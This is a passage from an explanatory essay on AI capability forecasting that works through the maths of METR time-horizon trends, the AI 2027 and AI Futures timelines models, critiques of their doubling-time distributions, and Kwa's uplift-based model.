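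At its inflection point, a sigmoid is at half its ceiling, and its growth rate on the logarithmic scale has fallen to half its initial value. A curve that passes near o3's 110 minutes in April 2025 and has its inflection point in June therefore has a ceiling of around four hours.

The sigmoid had a much lower mean squared error than METR's exponential, 27 compared with 340. But these errors are measured in minutes, while METR fits its line to the logarithm of the time horizon. Missing o3's 110 minutes by 10% adds 121 to the sum of squared errors. Putting GPT-2 at one minute instead of 2 seconds, which is 30 times too high, adds only about 1. The comparison therefore depends almost entirely on the last few models and hardly tests how well either curve describes growth since 2019.

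Ge and colleagues also proposed a more detailed model in which progress comes from two technologies:

time horizon = γ₁ · base · (1 + γ₂ · reasoning)

"Base" is the ability of the underlying language model, and "reasoning" is the gain from training it to work through problems step by step, which OpenAI's o1 introduced in 2024. Each follows its own sigmoid. The fitted inflection points are November 2024 for base ability and June 2026 for reasoning. In this model, reasoning sustained overall growth after base ability started to level off, and growth will end unless another breakthrough follows.

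They proved a general result for a simplified version that multiplies several sigmoids with evenly spaced inflection points. Before the first inflection point, the product grows exponentially. As each technology levels off, the growth rate falls, and after the last inflection point the product approaches a plateau. A forecaster could see years of exponential growth without knowing how many technologies were left to level off. The simplified version can't explain why METR's trend has been faster since 2024, because its growth rate can only fall. The fitted model can, because its reasoning term switches on partway through.

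Ge and colleagues present this as a plausible alternative and say they aren't trying to establish a rigorous forecast. They acknowledge that they tested the curves on the same data they used to fit them, that their two-technology model has more parameters than METR's, and that comparing errors across fitting methods isn't fair. They also consider continued exponential growth plausible. *Position*, a later version for the machine-learning conference ICML, keeps the disclaimer and calls for better ways to evaluate AI forecasts, although its full title states outright that AI capabilities are not increasing exponentially.

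New data soon contradicted the single sigmoid. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, which was not among the 15 models, was already above the curve's ceiling of about four hours, although its error bars were wide. Opus 4.6, released in the same month as the paper, has a time horizon of 12 hours, three times that ceiling. These results rule out a plateau at four hours, but not one at a higher level. Planned Obsolescence (2026), a blog by a researcher who now works at METR, also reported that its forecasts for AI software engineering in 2026 already seemed much too conservative a month after publication.

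### How long should a trend last?

Scott Alexander replied to such arguments in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026). He accepts that every exponential eventually levels off but argues that this gives no reason to expect it to happen now. He gives examples of forecasters who kept predicting an imminent change of trend, including official forecasters who repeatedly predicted that growth in new solar installations would level off. Someone who understands what drives a trend may be able to predict its end, as an engineer could estimate the maximum speed of a type of jet engine. For anyone who doesn't, Alexander recommends Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that a process will continue for about as long as it has already lasted.

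The rule follows from assuming that we are observing the trend at a random point in its life. If it has lasted T years, then

chance that it changes within x years = x / (T + x)

Alexander dates the current era of AI progress from 2019, so T is 7 years. The chance of a change within two years is 2/9, or 22%, and reaches 50% after seven years. Seven years is the median, though he calls it an average. The formula gives very long-lived trends enough probability to make the mean infinite.

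The formula gives a forecaster a rough estimate of how likely the trend is to change before the target is reached. If the target is six years away on the current trend, that chance is 6/13, or 46%. If every change permanently stopped progress short of the target, the chance of ever reaching it would be only 54%, and a slightly more distant target would have no median date.

That result depends heavily on when the trend began. If METR's trend bent in early 2024, the present growth rate was about two years old when Alexander wrote, and the same formula gives a 50% chance of another change within two years. The formula also doesn't give the direction of the change. The 2024 bend, if it was real, was a speed-up, and another speed-up would make the median date earlier.

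## The AI 2027 timelines model and its doubling-time distribution

Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, produced the forecast behind AI 2027, an April 2025 scenario in which AI becomes superhuman at coding by March 2027. They simulated thousands of possible futures, each with its own target, doubling time and shape of growth, and assigned explicit probabilities to growth speeding up, slowing down or staying exponential. The AI Futures Project replaced the model in December 2025, but the argument it started is still useful here. One critic claimed that the spread in the model's doubling times was itself producing the early dates.

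### How the model worked

The target was a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply. The company would have to be able to use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many copies of the AI as it has human research engineers, with each copy finishing tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

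Lifland and Jurkovic built two models. The simpler one, the time-horizon model, extends METR's trend from 15 minutes, the length of task on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded 80% of the time. Each simulated future goes through the same steps:

1. It draws the time horizon that a superhuman coder needs. Lifland's median was 10 years of human work, with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years. Jurkovic's median was 1.5 months. From 15 minutes, these medians are 16.3 and 10 doublings away.
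2. It draws a doubling time from a lognormal distribution with an 80% interval from 2.5 to 9 months.
3. It picks a shape. Lifland gave 45% to exponential growth, 45% to superexponential growth in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and 10% to growth in which each takes 10% more. Jurkovic's weights were 50%, 40% and 10%.
4. It adds time for making the AI fast and cheap enough, with a median of 4 months, and subtracts about a month because companies have better models internally than they have released.
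5. It shortens the total to allow for AI speeding up AI research.

The doubling times in the second step came from judgement. METR's long-run trend suggested 7 months, its trend since 2024 suggested 3.5, and a separate coding benchmark suggested 2.5. Lifland and Jurkovic give their median as about 4.5 months, but the median of a lognormal distribution is the geometric mean of its 10th and 90th percentiles, which is 4.7 months here. The log spread is 0.5, the same as in the earlier example with ten doublings of 6 months.

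For the last step, Lifland's median estimates were that AI already made research on algorithms about 1.1 times as fast and superhuman coders would make it 8.5 times as fast. He attributed half of AI progress to algorithms and half to computing power, which AI doesn't speed up in the model. With superhuman coders, overall progress would therefore run at 4.75 times its 2024 pace.

With Lifland's estimates, the time-horizon model gave a median of August 2027 and an 80% interval from October 2025 to 2039. He put more weight on a second model, benchmarks and gaps, which gave a median of December 2028. It starts when AI matches roughly the best human score on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. It then adds the time needed for five doublings of the time horizon, from a median of about 2.7 hours to about 89 hours. It also adds the time needed to close six other gaps, such as handling large codebases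 and working without feedback. For those five doublings, Lifland and Jurkovic used a much wider lognormal distribution, with an 80% interval from 0.5 to 18 months.

### Johnson's objection to the lognormal

Peter Johnson argued in a LessWrong comment that a lognormal distribution is the wrong choice for doubling times because it gives far too much probability to extremely short ones. He preferred an inverse Gaussian distribution with the same mean and variance. An inverse Gaussian describes how long a noisy process with a known growth rate takes to reach a target. Lifland replied that he had plotted the two distributions and they looked very similar. Johnson then narrowed his claim to the wide distribution in the gaps model.

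The numbers bear out Lifland's reply for the narrow distribution. All the doubling times in the table are in months:

| Distribution | 10th percentile | Median | Mean | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow lognormal | 2.5 | 4.7 | 5.4 | 9.0 |
| Inverse Gaussian, same mean and variance | 2.5 | 4.7 | 5.4 | 9.1 |
| Wide lognormal | 0.5 | 3.0 | 8.0 | 18.0 |
| Inverse Gaussian, same mean and variance | 0.4 | 2.1 | 8.0 | 18.7 |

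Johnson's narrower claim is about the difference between the two lognormals. Lifland and Jurkovic presented the wide distribution as an adjustment towards faster growth, but its mean doubling time is longer than the narrow one's, 8.0 months instead of 5.4. Its median is shorter, and its 10th percentile is a fifth as long. The mean could rise while the median fell because the log spread increased from 0.5 to 1.4, which widened the gap between them. For five doublings at a constant rate, the median time falls from 24 months to 15, and the 10th percentile falls from 12.5 months to 2.5.

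Changing to an inverse Gaussian would not have fixed this. An inverse Gaussian with the same mean and variance as the wide lognormal has an even shorter median and gives a 29% chance of a doubling time below one month, compared with 22% for the lognormal. Johnson is right only about the shortest doubling times. The chance of a doubling time below a tenth of a month (about three days) is 0.7% with the lognormal and 0.03% with the inverse Gaussian.

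Johnson had a better argument, based on what the wide distribution would mean if it described noise. The mean and variance of an inverse Gaussian doubling time determine the growth rate g and the noise K of the underlying process. The narrow distribution corresponds to g = 1.55 and K = 0.55 per year, and the wide one to g = 1.04 and K = 2.09. Expected capability grows at g + K²/2, so noise contributes 9% of that growth in the narrow case and 68% in the wide one. Johnson's test for a sensible growth process amounts to requiring that K²/2 be much smaller than g. The wide distribution fails this test, and he concluded that the fast dates came more from uncertainty than from the estimated growth rate.

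The model draws one doubling time and applies it to all five doublings, so the spread represents uncertainty about the growth rate rather than noise. If each doubling had its own independent draw from the inverse Gaussian, the 10th percentile of their total time would be about 8 months instead of a little over 2. Johnson acknowledged that his argument depended on the source of the uncertainty in the doubling time.

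### Did the spread make the gaps model too early?

The effect of narrowing the doubling-time distribution depends on whether its median or mean stays fixed. Suppose we cut the wide distribution's log spread from 1.4 back to 0.5. If we keep its median of 3.0 months, five doublings still take 15 months. If we keep its mean of 8.0 months, the median doubling time rises to 7.0 months, and five doublings take 35 months. Johnson pointed out this delay as a sign that fast timelines were "incidental to and reflective of other issues in the model", not as a proposed repair.

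Keeping the median fixed is closer to what Lifland and Jurkovic did, since they specified percentiles, not a mean. They lowered the median because growth might have sped up by the time AI reached the top RE-Bench score, and because they thought METR's trend would overshoot their milestone in some respects. The lower median therefore reflects a judgement about the rate and would remain if the spread were removed.

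Johnson's objection still holds for the very early dates. With the new median but the old spread, the 10th percentile of the doubling time would be 1.6 months. Lowering the median therefore made progress at that percentile 1.6 times as fast, and widening the distribution made it another 3.2 times as fast. The gaps model gave a 10% chance of a superhuman coder by December 2025, eight months after publication, and much of its probability of such rapid progress came from a tail that Lifland and Jurkovic had aggregated by intuition.

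Johnson said he would trust the model more if it had a similar median but fewer immediate arrivals, and that he would then believe more strongly in a superhuman coder before 2030.

A physicist who writes under the name titotal criticised the choice of centre because the model applied the faster doubling time to every future, including those in which growth was supposed to stay exponential. In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, Lifland and his colleagues agreed that this was not ideal but said that correcting it would have made little difference. At the median doubling times, using the faster one shortens the forecast by about 9 months before accounting for any research speed-up. By comparison, Lifland's medians for the six other gaps add up to 24.5 months.

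### Why superexponential dates hardly depend on the target

The time-horizon model uses only the narrow distribution, but its superexponential branch makes the doubling time unusually important. If the first doubling takes t₁ months and each later one takes 10% less time, the first n doublings take

t₁ · (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 10 · t₁ · (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

As n grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so even infinitely many doublings take only ten times as long as the first. If the first doubling takes 4.7 months, the time horizon becomes infinite after 47 months, in early 2029. The table shows that the start and the target then make little difference. It leaves out cost, speed and AI-assisted research.

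| Start and target | Doublings | Months, exponential | Months, superexponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes to 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | 10 | 47 | 31 |
| 15 minutes to 10 years (Lifland) | 16.3 | 77 | 39 |
| 15 nanoseconds to 10 years | 52.1 | 247 | 47 |
| Any start to an infinite time horizon | Infinite | Never | 47 |

Lowering the starting time horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, a factor of 60 billion, delays reaching Lifland's target by only 8 months. Raising the target has a similarly weak effect. Increasing the required time horizon from one month to 1,200 years, the ends of his 80% interval, raises the time needed to reach it from 30 months to 43.

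The time to any target is still proportional to the first doubling time, t₁. Cutting t₁ from 9 months to 2.5 shortens the time to Lifland's 10-year target from 74 months to 21. For a fixed target, a lognormal doubling time therefore gives a lognormal arrival time with the same log spread, as it does under exponential growth, and the median doubling time still determines the median date.

### Uncertainty in the full time-horizon model

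That rule no longer holds when the target and the shape are also uncertain. To see the effect of each source of uncertainty, we add them one at a time to Lifland's estimates, again leaving out cost, speed and AI-assisted research.

With exponential growth and a required time horizon of exactly 10 years, the median arrival time is 77 months. Making the required horizon uncertain lowers the median to 74 months. Lifland's distribution for that horizon is lognormal, so the number of doublings needed is normally distributed, with a mean of 16.3 and a standard deviation of 5.4. Needing 5.4 fewer doublings cuts the arrival time to 67% of its central value, while needing 5.4 more raises it to 133%. The decrease is proportionally larger, since the arrival time would have to rise to 149% to match it. This asymmetry lowers the median slightly when the number of doublings is multiplied by a lognormal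 doubling time. Lifland and his colleagues explain the same effect in their reply and also found it small.

Adding the other two shapes, with Lifland's weights, has a much larger effect. It lowers the median from 74 months to about 55, mostly because he gives superexponential growth a 45% weight.

If the doubling time were exactly 4.7 months, with the target and the shape still uncertain, every superexponential future would reach its target within 47 months. Those futures make up 45% of the total, so only another 5% would have to come from futures with other shapes to reach half, and those with the lowest targets would provide it by about month 46. With the doubling time's actual spread, many superexponential futures take longer than 47 months, and the median moves from 46 months to 55. In this model, spread in the doubling time therefore makes the median date later, even though the median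 doubling time stays the same.

The same spread raises the chance of arrival within two years from about 3% to 12%. Johnson's complaint about early dates is therefore partly valid here too, but the spread can't explain why the model's median was so early.

### Titotal's critique and the reply

Titotal published a long critique of both models in June 2025, objecting in part that the superexponential curve reached infinity at the same date however low the starting time horizon was. Lifland and his colleagues answered that anyone who lowers the starting time horizon should also assume a longer first doubling time, because how hard it is to double depends on what the AI can already do.

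In their example, the doubling time is 5 months at a time horizon of 15 minutes, but the curve now starts at one millisecond, which adds 19.8 doublings. To have a 5-month doubling time when it reaches 15 minutes, the curve must take 5/0.9^19.8, or about 40 months, for its first doubling. The infinite time horizon then arrives after more than 33 years instead of about 4. The arrival time therefore depends on the starting point, but it still depends only weakly on the target. Once the curve reaches 15 minutes, it takes only about a year longer to reach 1,200 years than to reach one month.

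Titotal also thought Lifland and Jurkovic had given too much weight to superexponential growth. Lifland and his colleagues conceded that their original reasoning was underdeveloped, but they now think the weight should have been higher than 45%. An AI that could do every task people can do, with at least an 80% success rate, would have an infinite time horizon, which exponential growth can't reach in finite time. They also expect skills such as planning and correcting mistakes to carry over from one long task to another, which would make later doublings easier.

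If such an AI ever arrives, the time horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially, but growth could stay close to exponential until shortly before the AI arrives. The model makes the much more specific assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, from a horizon of 15 minutes onwards. Lifland and his colleagues say they chose this curve for its simplicity and remain very uncertain about its form. They also agree with titotal that many different curves fit METR's past data.

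Titotal found the most consequential error by running the research speed-up backwards in time. The code multiplied the speed of algorithmic research by a constant factor for each month of progress, taking it from 1.1 to 8.5 times the unassisted speed. Going back from the starting date, the calculated speed fell below 1 within about three months, which would mean that AI had been slowing research down. Lifland had meant to apply the constant factor only to the gain over unassisted research, which rises from 0.1 to 7.5. Halfway to the target, the intended formula gives a speed of 1.87, but the code gave 3.06.

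Lifland and his colleagues say that the time-horizon model typically required about 60 months of progress at the 2024 pace. If half of progress comes from algorithms, the faulty formula cuts this to 31 months and the intended one to 39. The gap of nearly 8 months is close to the 9-month difference they found when they reran the full simulation.

After the correction, the superexponential curve fitted METR's earlier time horizons much better, while the exponential curve fitted the earliest of them worse. Lifland and his colleagues attributed the improvement largely to luck, since they hadn't tested the model against past data before publishing it.

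### From August 2027 to November 2029

Lifland had already revised both models in May 2025, with changes that he says Johnson suggested or inspired. The table shows how each change, and then the later code correction, affected the median of the time-horizon model with Lifland's estimates.

| Change | Effect on the median (months) |
|---|---|
| Diminishing returns to research effort | 13 later |
| Superexponential growth may begin later, at longer time horizons | 5 later |
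| Uncertainty about software's share of progress | 3 later |
| Uncertainty about how much each doubling shortens | 1 later |
| Software's share raised from 50% to 55% | 1 earlier |
| New forecasts of research staff and computing power | None |
| All May changes together | 18 later |
| Corrected research speed-up | 9 later |

The May revision moved the median from August 2027 to February 2029, and the corrected code moved it to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The separate effects of the May changes don't add up to 18 months because the changes interact and because each estimate comes from only 5,000 simulations, which leaves an error of a month or two.

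A coding error accounted for 9 of the 27 months. Most of the rest came from changing how the model represents progress, mainly by making each further gain in research harder to achieve. Before May, the model had sped up research without properly accounting for those diminishing returns, a structural flaw unrelated to the width of its distributions.

Only two of the changes added uncertainty, and they account for about 4 months of delay when measured separately. This delay is close to the simulation error, so its exact size is uncertain, but neither change made the median earlier. None of the changes altered the doubling-time distributions that Johnson had criticised.

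The May revision also moved the median of the gaps model from December 2028 to March 2030. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) introduced a replacement that put full automation of coding three to five years later than the previous model, largely because it predicted that AI would speed up research less before that point.

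## The AI Futures Model and the change in difficulty per doubling

The AI 2027 timelines model tracked how the time horizon doubled over calendar time. Its replacement, the AI Futures Model, tracks how it doubles as effective compute grows. Effective compute is the computing power used to train an AI multiplied by the efficiency of its software. In its December 2025 post on the model, the AI Futures Project explains that a shortage of chips, money or recruits could slow METR's trend, while automated research could speed it up. The simulation includes both effects, so the same number of doublings can take more or less time depending on when they happen.

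The milestone is an automated coder, an AI that could replace the whole coding staff of a leading AI company. It has to be as productive alone, using 5% of the company's computing power, as the human coders would be without AI. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, two of the model's authors, enter their own estimates into the model and get different dates. The most relevant estimates here are the present doubling time, the time horizon that an automated coder needs at an 80% success rate, and the doubling difficulty growth factor.

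### What the factor does to the date

The factor sets how much easier or harder each doubling of the time horizon is than the one before. At a factor of 1, every doubling takes the same multiple of effective compute. Below 1, each successive doubling takes a smaller multiple, and above 1, each takes a larger one.

Suppose effective compute grows tenfold a year and the time horizon doubles in 6 months. That doubling takes half an order of magnitude of effective compute, or a 3.2-fold increase. If the growth factor is 0.9, the next doubling takes 0.45 orders of magnitude (2.8-fold) and the one after that 0.405 (2.5-fold). While effective compute keeps growing tenfold a year, the three doublings take 6, 5.4 and 4.9 months, as in the superexponential branch of the 2025 model. If growth slows to half an order of magnitude a year, every remaining doubling takes twice as long as it would have otherwise.

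The table gives the months until AI reaches three possible requirements, assuming its time horizon at 80% success starts at one hour and the next doubling takes 4.5 months. With 2,000 hours in a work-year, a one-year horizon is 11 doublings away, a three-year horizon is 12.6, and a 125-year horizon, roughly Lifland's estimate, is 17.9. In the last column, effective compute grows half as fast from the fifth year on.

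| Factor | 1 year | 3 years | 125 years | 125 years, with the slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 64 | 76 | 126 | 204 |
| 1 | 49 | 56 | 81 | 113 |
| 0.95 | 39 | 43 | 54 | 60 |
| 0.9 | 31 | 33 | 38 | 38 |
| 0.8 | 21 | 21 | 22 | 22 |

At a factor of 0.8, the one-year and 125-year requirements are met six weeks apart, but at 1.05 they are met more than five years apart even without the slowdown. The slowdown delays the late dates further but does not change the early ones. With the same present doubling time, a forecast made at the start of 2026 could give any date from late 2027 to 2043 for the 125-year requirement.

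The full model is just as sensitive to the change in difficulty per doubling. METR remarked in January 2026 that this factor alone can move the date of the first automated coder between 2028 and 2050. Thomas Kwa's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (METR, 2026) gives the later date as 2049. One reader who set the factor to 1 on the model's website got 2042.

Kokotajlo tried the same change in December with his own estimates, and his date moved from 2029 to 2034. When he also shortened the doubling time from 5.5 months to about 4, the date moved back to 2030. If the wait were proportional to the doubling time, the date would have moved back only to late 2031 or 2032. The slowdown in chips and hiring probably explains the difference, because on a faster trend more of the doublings happen before the slowdown begins. He wasn't sure he should keep the required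 horizon fixed when he changed the factor, because a time horizon that never becomes infinite would have to mean something different.

### Why past data hardly constrain the factor

METR's doubling time has shortened since 2024, which could mean that the factor is below 1 or that effective compute has grown faster. The factor relates the time horizon to effective compute, so if both grow twice as fast as before, each doubling of the time horizon still takes the same growth in effective compute and the factor is 1. Nobody has measured effective compute well. To tell the two explanations apart, forecasters need to know how quickly software has become more efficient, and Kwa calls the estimates of that highly uncertain.

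Kokotajlo leaned against the view that the speed-up was superexponential growth. Progress on other benchmarks also sped up at the same time, including some where nobody expects superexponential growth. He thought the more likely cause was that AI companies had begun to spend far more on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error. They can't keep increasing that spending at the same pace once it makes up most of the cost of training, so he expected growth to slow towards its long-run average.

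Even with perfect records of effective compute, recent data would be little help in distinguishing between similar values of the factor. If the next doubling will take 4.5 months, the last three took 13.5 months at a factor of 1 and 15 months at a factor of 0.95. That 1.5-month gap is about a third of a doubling, well within the measurement error for a single model. Over the 17.9 doublings to a 125-year horizon, the same two factors give dates 27 months apart. A longer record would distinguish them better, but it would include older models that companies trained by quite different methods.

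The factor may also change as tasks get longer. Greenblatt argued in 2025 that people use much the same skills for a project of a few months as for one of a few years, but need further skills to move from week-long projects to ones lasting several months. On that view, doublings would become much easier only after AI can handle tasks of a month or more. He gave a 10–15% chance that superexponential growth would make doublings twice as fast, on average, before AI could do month-long tasks at 80% success, and put Kokotajlo's figure at about 35%. If Greenblatt is right, data on tasks of a few hours would not reveal the factor for these longer tasks.

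The meaning of the longer horizons is also unclear. METR points out that its tasks are all self-contained, so they can't show whether an AI with a three-year time horizon could do a three-year project without feedback from a manager or would need the normal amount. The required horizon is therefore as hard to determine as the factor.

### The April 2026 revision

Three months after publishing the model, its authors changed some of their estimates and got earlier dates, as the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports:

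| | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time (months) | 5.5, then 4 | 5.5, then 4.5 |
| Required horizon at 80% success | 3 years, then 1 | No change reported |
| Median date for an automated coder | Late 2029, then mid-2028 | Early 2032, then mid-2030 |
| Shift in the median (months) | About 16 | About 19 |

At the end of December, Lifland's old median was about 73 months away. If the wait is proportional to the doubling time, cutting the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4.5 removes 13 months, or about 70% of the shift in his median. A higher starting point could explain part of the other 6 months. Claude Opus 4.6 was about 0.7 doublings above where a 5.5-month trend from Claude Opus 4.5 would have put it, which would bring the median about 3 months closer. This estimate is rough because it uses time horizons at 50% success, while the model uses 80%.

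Kokotajlo's median was about 46 months away, and under the same proportional rule, his new doubling time shortens that by nearly 13 months. After seeing what Opus 4.6 could do, he also decided that an automated coder would need a time horizon of only one year instead of three, which removes 1.6 doublings. If every doubling takes 4 months, this saves another 6 months, and the total of 19 is more than the whole shift. With a factor of 0.9 and a starting horizon of one hour, the removed doublings save only 2 months because they come at the end, when doublings are short, so the total is about 15.

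The faster doubling time therefore explains roughly 10 to 13 of his 16 months, and the lower requirement explains 2 to 9. The ranges are wide partly because the split depends on which change is counted first. Removing 1.6 doublings saves more time if each takes 5.5 months than if each takes 4. The totals fit a factor below 1 slightly better than a factor of 1, but the authors give their medians only to the nearest part of a year, and an error of a few months in either date would make a factor of 1 fit better.

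The effects of the other changes are harder to separate. The April update also switched to METR's Time Horizon 1.1, added three newly evaluated models and revised the estimate of how much AI already helps with coding. The added models raised the starting point and contributed to the choice of a shorter doubling time. The medians also reflect judgement as well as the model's output. In December, Lifland's model gave late 2030 and he reported mid-2032, although the April update starts from early 2032. Kokotajlo's experiment with exponential growth also shows that the proportional rule can understate the effect of a faster rate.

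In both cases the middle of the distribution for the doubling time moved, and the median dates moved in the same direction. Neither shift required any change in uncertainty about the doubling time.

### Allowing for mistakes in the model

In December, Kokotajlo and Lifland also both allowed for the chance that the model was wrong. Kokotajlo kept his median but widened the range on both sides, putting a 9% chance on things "going crazy" by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance on still having no AGI in 2050. Lifland moved his median about a year and a half later and raised his 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085, mainly because he had intuitively allowed for mistakes in the AI 2027 model and was glad he had. He also thought that a shortage of training data, which the model leaves out, would probably slow progress.

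Brendan Halstead, another author, made an adjustment like Lifland's in August. His estimates gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He lowered these to 60% and 80%, partly because he thought unknown factors should make the median later. Doubt about the model changed the median for the two authors who thought its errors were more likely to be in one direction than the other.

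### Kwa's simpler model

Kwa objected to a forecast that depended so heavily on a factor nobody could measure. His own model has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model, and instead of time horizons it uses uplift, which is how much AI multiplies researchers' output.

Let f be the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. People then put all their effort into the rest. If AI does half the tasks, each remaining task gets twice as much human effort, so the uplift is 2. In general the uplift, u, is 1/(1 − f). Kwa assumes that f follows an S-curve as the logarithm of effective compute rises, which is the same as assuming that

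u − 1 = f/(1 − f) = (E/E_half)^v

where E is effective compute, E_half is the level at which AI can do half the tasks, and v sets how quickly better AI turns into more automation. As long as effective compute grows exponentially, u − 1 does too, so T = n · D gives the time to any level of uplift.

METR gives Kwa's starting values for January 2026. Software efficiency grows fivefold a year and computing power 2.6-fold, so effective compute grows 13-fold. With his range of 1.5 to 4.2 for 1/v, u − 1 doubles every 4.9 to 13.6 months. AI could already do 25% to 50% of the tasks, so 99% automation is 6.6 to 8.2 doublings of u − 1 away. The longest doubling time is nearly three times the shortest, while the largest number of doublings is only a quarter more than the smallest, so the growth rate accounts for most of the uncertainty in the date.

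Unlike this calculation, Kwa's simulations include the extra progress from automated research, the growing difficulty of improving software, and an assumed slowdown in the growth of computing power after 2029. His summary of the results gives a median date of late 2032 for more than 99% automation, while his discussion gives mid-2032. The date was most sensitive to 1/v and to how quickly software becomes harder to improve. Kwa deliberately left out superexponential growth and complete automation, both of which would have made the date earlier. He concluded that any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalled or people slowed it on purpose.

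An AI Futures Model author replied that Kwa's model was implausibly confident about 99% automation before 2040. Kwa agreed that his overall view was less certain than his model. Another reader objected that Kwa had treated removing an uncertain factor as an improvement in itself, although reality might be as uncertain as the larger model implied. Kwa answered that his range for uplift was an educated guess, but so were the AI Futures Project's 125-year requirement and its assumption that each doubling would be, say, 10% faster than the last. He said that guessing present uplift led to a narrower range of dates.

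### Can a check against 2025 rule out late dates?

Kwa writes in his note that testing his model on data from before 2026 is probably not feasible, because AI automated very little research before 2025. In the discussion that followed, he proposed a test with only two data points. If the uplift u was 1.6 at the start of 2026 and at most 1.25 a year earlier, then u − 1 rose from 0.25 or less to 0.6, so it doubled in 9.5 months or less. Reaching an uplift of 20, with AI doing 95% of the tasks, would take another five doublings.

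Kwa calculated that AI would have a time horizon of about 14 years by then, far below the 125 years that the AI Futures Model required. He therefore thought an automated coder should arrive before about 2045, even with a growth factor of 1. Compared with 2049, this removes only the last few years of the range. Faster growth in uplift would remove more.

The test depends heavily on the uplift figure for 2025, when uplift was small and hard to measure. If uplift was already 1.4 at the start of that year, u − 1 took about 20 months to double, and the test doesn't rule out the late dates. The AI Futures Model's author doubted that uplift could give much tighter intervals, though he could accept similar or slightly tighter ones. He saw little evidence about uplift's current level or trend. The 1.6 came from an out-of-date line on the project's website, and the model used 1.8. He also explained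 that uplift in his model at that time affected the speed of research but didn't set the capability an automated coder needed, so Kwa's test wouldn't directly have changed that requirement.

They did agree that uplift could plausibly become the better measure by the end of 2026. Several new estimates of uplift appeared during the year, but they differ even on its present level. METR (2026) reported in February that its latest experiment on developers' productivity gave an unreliable signal, probably too low, because more and more developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI. *My picture of the present in AI* (2026) put the engineering speed-up at OpenAI and Anthropic at 1.6, up from 1.4 at the start of the year. Anthropic's staff were merging code at eight times the 2021–2024 rate, and Kwa (2026) argued in July that this implied coding agents more than doubled a researcher's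 output. He assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and others at METR disagreed with him.

These figures don't all measure the same thing. Making each researcher faster helps more than hiring the same proportion of extra researchers, because people working in parallel get in each other's way. In the AI Futures Model, a speed-up of 1.6 helps about as much as having 2.6 times as many coders. Confusing the two means confusing a u − 1 of 0.6 with one of 1.6, an error of 1.4 doublings. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* nevertheless treats present uplift as an unusually testable point of disagreement, since a reliable measurement should change the dates that people on both sides predict.

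### Uplift and revenue in the August 2026 update

By August, the AI Futures Project preferred uplift to time horizons for predicting when the automated coder would arrive. The simple version of the uplift method has three inputs. Kokotajlo's medians for them were a present coding uplift (u) of 2, a doubling time of 5 months for u − 1, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. Growth in u − 1 from 1 to 19 takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, which gives an arrival date of May 2028.

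The requirement is much less of a problem here than it was with time horizons. The full model puts it at 32 instead of 20, which adds only 0.7 doublings, whereas time horizons of 1 year and 125 years are 7 doublings apart. The starting point is a bigger problem. Kokotajlo treats 1.04, from an experiment by METR, as something like a lower bound, and a survey of Anthropic's staff in April gave 4. The corresponding values of u − 1 are 0.04 and 3, which are 6.2 doublings apart. At 5 months per doubling, the automated coder arrives in spring 2030 with the lower value and autumn 2027 with the higher one.

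The rate is no better known. The next table converts several estimates of it into doubling times for u − 1 and shows how long the 4.25 doublings from an uplift of 2 to an uplift of 20 would take at each. The two METR rows use a survey in which METR (2026) asked people how much AI had changed the value of their work.

| Estimate | Change in uplift | Doubling time of u − 1 (months) | Months from 2 to 20 |
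|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic staff surveys | 1.25 to 4 in 7 months | 2.0 | 8 |
| The same, corrected by the AI Futures Project | | 3.5 | 15 |
| Kokotajlo's median | | 5 | 21 |
| METR survey, looking back from March 2026 | 1.3 to 2 in a year | 6.9 | 29 |
| Kwa's two-point test | 1.25 to 1.6 in a year | 9.5 | 40 |
| METR survey, forecast for March 2027 | 2 to 2.5 in a year | 20.5 | 87 |

The correction in the second row adjusts for Claude Mythos Preview, the model behind the 4, being ahead of Anthropic's usual trend. The surveys also differ in that the 1.25 is a median among heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool, while the 4 is a geometric mean from a later survey. If respondents exaggerated u − 1 by the same factor in both surveys, the doubling time would be unaffected, but it would change if enthusiasm for the newest model made them exaggerate more. METR expects changes in speed to exceed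 changes in value, and its respondents reported a larger change in speed, with a median of 3. Even allowing for these differences, doubling times from 2 to 20 months don't suggest that uplift estimates have narrowed the uncertainty about the growth rate.

Uplift makes the shape of the curve less important. The full model lets the S-curve level off slightly above 100%, so that AI eventually does every coding task. This makes u − 1 speed up as the automated coder gets close, but before that it grows almost exponentially. A change in difficulty also has less room to compound over four or five doublings than over 11 or 18.

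The revenue method assumes that the leading AI company's yearly revenue rises tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch AI's capability index, which rises by about 15 points a year in the model. The AI Futures Model projects that revenue growth will slow, however, and uses a present growth factor of 5 to 7 a year, a doubling time of 4.3 to 5.2 months. The method also requires a guess at the company's yearly revenue when it has an automated coder. A tenfold error in that guess moves the date by 14 to 17 months. Revenue can also grow for reasons unrelated to capability, such as a company using more of its computers to serve customers.

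The authors combined the forecasts from time horizons, uplift and revenue into a weighted mixture. All three gave similar dates, so the weights matter less. If forecasts have the same median, their mixture has that median too, whatever the weights and however wide each forecast is. The agreement made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident, but it is weak evidence because the same people chose the inputs for all three forecasts. They acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favored their existing views, and Lifland had seen the results of the simple uplift model before he set his inputs for the full one.

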